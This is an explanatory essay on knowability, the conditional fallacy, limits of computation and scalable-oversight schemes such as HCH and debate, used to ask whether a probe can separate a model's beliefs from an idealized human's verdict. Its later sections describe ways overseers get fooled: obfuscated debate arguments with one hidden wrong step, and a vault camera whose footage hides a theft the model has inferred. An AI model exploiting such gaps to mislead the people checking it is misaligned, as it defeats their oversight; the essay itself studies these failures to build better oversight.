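In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that an absurd consequence follows if every truth is at least knowable by some possible person. He had received the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified decades later as Alonzo Church.

The table follows the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002). Kp means that someone knows p at some time, ◇ means "it is possible that", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

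| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → ◇Kp, for every p | Assumption: every truth is knowable |
| 2 | p ∧ ¬Kp | Assumption: p is a truth that nobody ever knows |
| 3 | ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | From lines 1 and 2, because line 2 is itself a truth |
| 4 | K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Assumption, made in order to refute it |
| 5 | Kp ∧ K¬Kp | From line 4, because knowing "A and B" means knowing each part |
| 6 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | From line 5, because people can know only what is true |
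| 7 | ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Line 6 is a contradiction, so line 4 is false |
| 8 | ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Lines 4 to 7 use only logic and the meaning of "know", so line 4 is impossible |
| 9 | ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Line 8 contradicts line 3, so if line 1 holds, line 2 is false |
| 10 | p → Kp | From line 9, for every p |

So if every truth is knowable, every truth is known by someone at some time. Since that is plainly false, some truths are unknowable. One of them is either "Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head, and nobody ever knows that the number was even" or the same statement with "odd" in place of "even". Nobody could know the true one, because anyone who discovered the number would make the statement false.

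One response is to adopt intuitionistic logic, which rejects the step from "p is not untrue" to "p is true". This blocks the move from line 9 to line 10, but line 9 is already a problem because it implies that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. Nobody will ever know that Caesar had an even number of hairs, or that he had an odd number, so line 9 implies that both claims are false.

Neil Tennant instead restricts line 1 to statements that someone could know without contradiction, and Michael Dummett restricts it to simple statements that contain no "and" or "not". Critics object that these restrictions serve only to avoid the paradox. That objection matters to a philosopher who wants to define truth, but much less to a tester, who can leave out statements about what nobody ever knows.

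Dorothy Edgington's response fits the idealized human better. She distinguishes the situation in which someone knows something from the situation their knowledge is about. A person in a merely possible situation might know that, in our actual world, Caesar had an even number of hairs and nobody ever knows it. Their knowledge doesn't make that statement false, because they aren't part of our world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics ask how a merely possible person could have thoughts about our world in particular. A tester can avoid this problem by stipulating that the idealized human judges a description of our world.

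### When the idealization changes the fact

Without that stipulation, adding the idealized human to the world can change the answer to a question. For example, "Nobody has read everything ever published" is true. But if someone had read everything, the statement would be false, and that person would know it. A feature that tracked their verdict would be wrong about our world, even though they made no mistake.

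The philosopher Robert Shope described this pattern in 1978 as the "conditional fallacy". It affects any attempt to define a fact by what would happen under conditions that might alter the fact. Alvin Plantinga turned it into an argument against theories such as Putnam's in 1982. Suppose that, as a matter of necessity, a statement is true exactly if ideally placed thinkers would believe it. Now apply this to the statement "There are ideally placed thinkers":

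1. If there were such thinkers, the statement would be true, so by the theory they would believe it.
2. By the theory again, whatever they would believe is true.
3. So there are ideally placed thinkers already.

If the theory is a necessary truth, such thinkers exist necessarily. No human being exists necessarily, so Plantinga concluded that the only sensible way to hold the theory is to believe in God.

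Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, show that the argument requires a single ideal situation for judging every truth. If each statement has its own ideal situation, the statement about ideal thinkers may need a different one, and the argument doesn't go through. Wright answers that some situations may be ideal for judging whether a person is in them. For example, the best position for judging whether there is a chair in the study may also be the best position for judging whether you are in the study with the lights on. Brogaard and Salerno don't think the theory commits anyone to theism, but they conclude that it can't avoid some version of the conditional fallacy without a radical change in logic.

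Wright's repair is to compare the belief with the facts in the same hypothetical situation: if people judged P under sufficiently good conditions, P would be true if and only if they believed it. The person who has read everything passes this test because they correctly believe that someone has read everything. But a tester's labels describe our world, where nobody is in that position, and the repaired condition doesn't determine whether P is true here.

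### What unlimited time leaves unsettled

Mathematics doesn't depend on lost evidence or on who exists, but even unlimited time wouldn't settle every mathematical question, at least if the idealized human reasons in a way that a computer could imitate.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The idealized human can do better if they are allowed to change their mind. They run the program and answer "No, it never stops" while it is running, then switch to "Yes" if it stops. They change their answer at most once and always settle on the right one, although they may never know that they have settled.

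Questions that a computable method can answer in this way are limit-decidable. The method may change its answer any finite number of times, as long as it ends up with the right one. Even this generous definition of the idealized human's verdict leaves out some questions.

One such question is whether a program stops on every input. Suppose a method M settles on the right answer for every program. We can write a program R that contains a copy of M. Given a number n, R runs M on the question "Does R stop on every input?" and stops as soon as M answers "No" at step n or later.

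- If M settles on "No", R will eventually see a late enough "No" for every n, so it stops on every input. The right answer was "Yes".
- If M settles on "Yes", then for every large enough n, R waits forever for a "No". The right answer was "No".

So M either answers this question incorrectly or never settles on an answer. Questions about programs can be translated into questions about whole numbers, so every computable method fails on some question of arithmetic. This limits what any single idealized human can get right, but there need not be one question on which they all fail, because the question differs from one method to the next.

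This limit also applies to language models, which are computer programs with much less time than the idealized human. A model therefore has no general way of knowing the answers that the human would miss. The human's verdict differs from the truth on these questions, but the model rarely has a reason to distinguish that verdict from its own belief.

### Verdicts that depend on the order of reading

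So far we have assumed that the idealized human reaches one final verdict. But a real person who reads the same books in a different order may reach a different verdict, because people tend to judge evidence by what they already believe. A perfect Bayesian would reach the same verdict either way, because multiplying the odds by the same numbers in any order gives the same result.

Suppose a reader starts undecided about a statement and reads five books in favor of it and five against. Each book doubles the odds in favor of its side if the reader is undecided or already agrees with it, but multiplies them by only 1.5 if the reader leans the other way. If the reader starts with the five favorable books, the odds that the statement is true rise to 32 to 1. The five opposing books then reduce them to 4.2 to 1, which leaves the reader about 81% sure that the statement is true. If the reader starts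 with the opposing books instead, they end up about 81% sure that it is false.

More reading doesn't necessarily help. Another ten books in the same order would take the favorable reader to about 18 to 1. An idealized human might notice this bias and correct it, but only if the specification says they reason better than the actual person, which changes h as well as i.

A tester could specify the order in which the person receives information, but any choice would be arbitrary. It would be better to count a verdict only if the person would reach it in every order, and otherwise to treat them as undecided. This is close to Wright's requirement that the grounds for a belief survive any further information.

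### Building the idealized human from ordinary ones

Two proposals from AI safety research try to define an idealized human without imagining someone who thinks for a million years. Paul Christiano's HCH ("humans consulting HCH") starts with an ordinary person who has, say, an hour to answer a question. They can pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who also have an hour and can consult further copies. This forms a tree of people who each do a small part of the work. The specification must limit the tree's depth, or the copies could consult each other forever.

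In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The idealized verdict is the one the judge would reach if both sides argued as well as possible.

HCH and debate can each be used to work out whether the opening player can force a win in a board game that lasts 100 moves, with two options at each move. In HCH, the person asks two copies of themselves about the two positions that could come next, each copy asks two more, and so on. After 100 moves, 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) copies look at final positions, and their answers pass back up the tree. In a debate, one side claims that the opening player can force a win and chooses that player's moves, while the other side chooses the opponent's moves. The judge looks only at the final position. If both sides play perfectly, the side with the right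 answer wins.

Computer scientists compare such procedures by the problems they can solve when the judge's working time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. The table assumes that people follow instructions perfectly, and that the depth of the tree and the length of the debate also grow only polynomially.

| Procedure | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | P: a computer can solve them quickly |
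| One person checking an argument from a single adviser | NP: a computer can quickly check a solution |
| Debate or HCH | PSPACE: a computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| One person with unlimited time and paper, who gives a final answer | Decidable: a computer can solve them eventually |
| One person with unlimited time and paper, who may change their answer | Limit-decidable |

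Debate and HCH therefore fall far short of a person with unlimited time, but if their assumptions hold, they are still vastly more powerful than the person they start with.

HCH assumes that people can split hard questions into parts small enough for an hour's work, even though nobody sees the whole problem. It also needs very reliable people. If an answer depends on 1,000 smaller answers that are each right 99.9% of the time, all of them will be right only 37% of the time. A majority vote among three copies doesn't help if the copies are identical and get the same question, because they will make the same mistake.

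Debate relies on false arguments being easier to expose than to construct. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how this can fail. Suppose one side presents a 100-step argument with one wrong step, and neither side knows which step is wrong. The honest side may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the mistake. If the judge checks a step at random, that step will be correct 99 times out of 100.

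HCH and debate also differ in whether they can add evidence. If a doctor hasn't seen the blood test, 10³⁰ copies of her haven't seen it either, so HCH adds thinking time but no new facts. In a debate, one side can tell the judge what the test showed, but the judge needs some way to check the claim because the other side can say the opposite.

### What a model could represent

A model processing a sentence can't run HCH or wait a million years for the idealized human's conclusion. It can at most estimate that conclusion, and the estimate is closely tied to the model's own belief.

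Let p be the model's credence in a statement. Suppose the model expects the idealized human to reach the wrong verdict at rate e, whether the statement is true or false. The human can reach the verdict "true" in two ways: the statement is true and they get it right, or it is false and they get it wrong. The model's probability for that verdict is therefore

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.02, the result is 0.882 + 0.002 = 0.884, only 0.016 below the model's own belief of 0.9.

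Rearranging the formula gives e + (1 − 2e)p. If e is the same for every question, the estimated verdict is the model's belief, p, compressed slightly towards 0.5. A linear probe that reads one can read the other after a change of scale, so the model would have one direction in its activations for both, and the tester would have no separate feature to find or rule out.

If e varies between questions, the match is less exact, but both values are always on the same side of 0.5 as long as the model's expected error rate never exceeds 50%. Rounded to true or false, they are the same for every question, so no label can distinguish them.

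The same formula covers a person who sometimes stays undecided. If their final credence is 0.5 with probability u and they otherwise get the answer right, their average final credence is u/2 + (1 − u)p, the same as for an error rate of u/2.

The two values can differ more when the human lacks evidence or concepts that the model has. The model may then expect errors in only one direction, so the chance of a "true" verdict has to be set separately for true and false statements. The bottom row of the table uses Christiano and colleagues' vault example, with a person who has unlimited time but only the camera footage. The statement is "The diamond is on the pedestal", and the model has inferred an undetectable theft.

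| Situation | Model's belief | Chance of verdict "true" if the statement is true | Chance of verdict "true" if it is false | Estimated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human has the model's evidence | 0.9 | 98% | 2% | 0.884 |
| Human has no relevant evidence | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Human has misleading footage | 0.05 | 100% | 98% | 0.981 |

Missing concepts can have the same effect as missing evidence, as in the attack that relies on an undiscovered property of transistors. (If the model's concepts no longer include anything like a diamond, even the model's belief about this statement may be undefined.)

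A person with access to everything ever published would have nearly all the evidence available to a model trained mostly on published text. The model's beliefs are more likely to differ from that person's if it also learns from private records or unpublished sensor readings.

### Agreement, indecision and error

Questions fall into three kinds, depending on whether the idealized human gets the answer right, stays undecided or gets it wrong. In the examples, the idealized human is the person with unlimited time and a complete library, except where the table specifies other evidence.

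| Idealized human's verdict | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the truth | Polio is contagious. The 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even. | Good published evidence exists, or a finite calculation gives the answer. |
| Stays undecided | Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head. The black hole contains a certain amount of matter. | No evidence survives or can reach anyone. |
| Is wrong | The diamond is on the pedestal, according to the footage. Earth has the only intelligent life in the universe, if a distant galaxy also has some. | The available evidence points the wrong way. |

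When an idealized human's beliefs match the truth, choosing the feature that tracks those beliefs instead of the one that tracks truth does no harm. They match on every statement with a computer-checkable proof, and probably on most textbook facts.

When the human stays undecided, their feature should be near 0.5, or near the probability based on general statistics. The model's belief will usually be near the same value, because the model also lacks the evidence that would settle the question. If the model does have that evidence, a tester who uses the human's feature loses some information but doesn't get a confident false answer.

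The tie is dangerous on questions where the human is wrong and the model can detect the error. There, the feature that tracks the human's beliefs would give a wrong answer with high confidence, and we should trust the model's own belief instead. The two features also differ most on these questions, so even a few correct labels would separate them. But those labels are hard to get, because no amount of studying the human's evidence would produce them.

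Whether an idealized human would reach the truth about a question can depend on what evidence we specify they have. Someone with only a library's records can't tell whether Lizzie Borden killed her parents. Someone who had been in the house on the morning of the murders might have seen who did it. If a forger had planted a convincing confession in the archives and left no trace of the forgery, the person in the library would believe she was guilty, whether or not she was.
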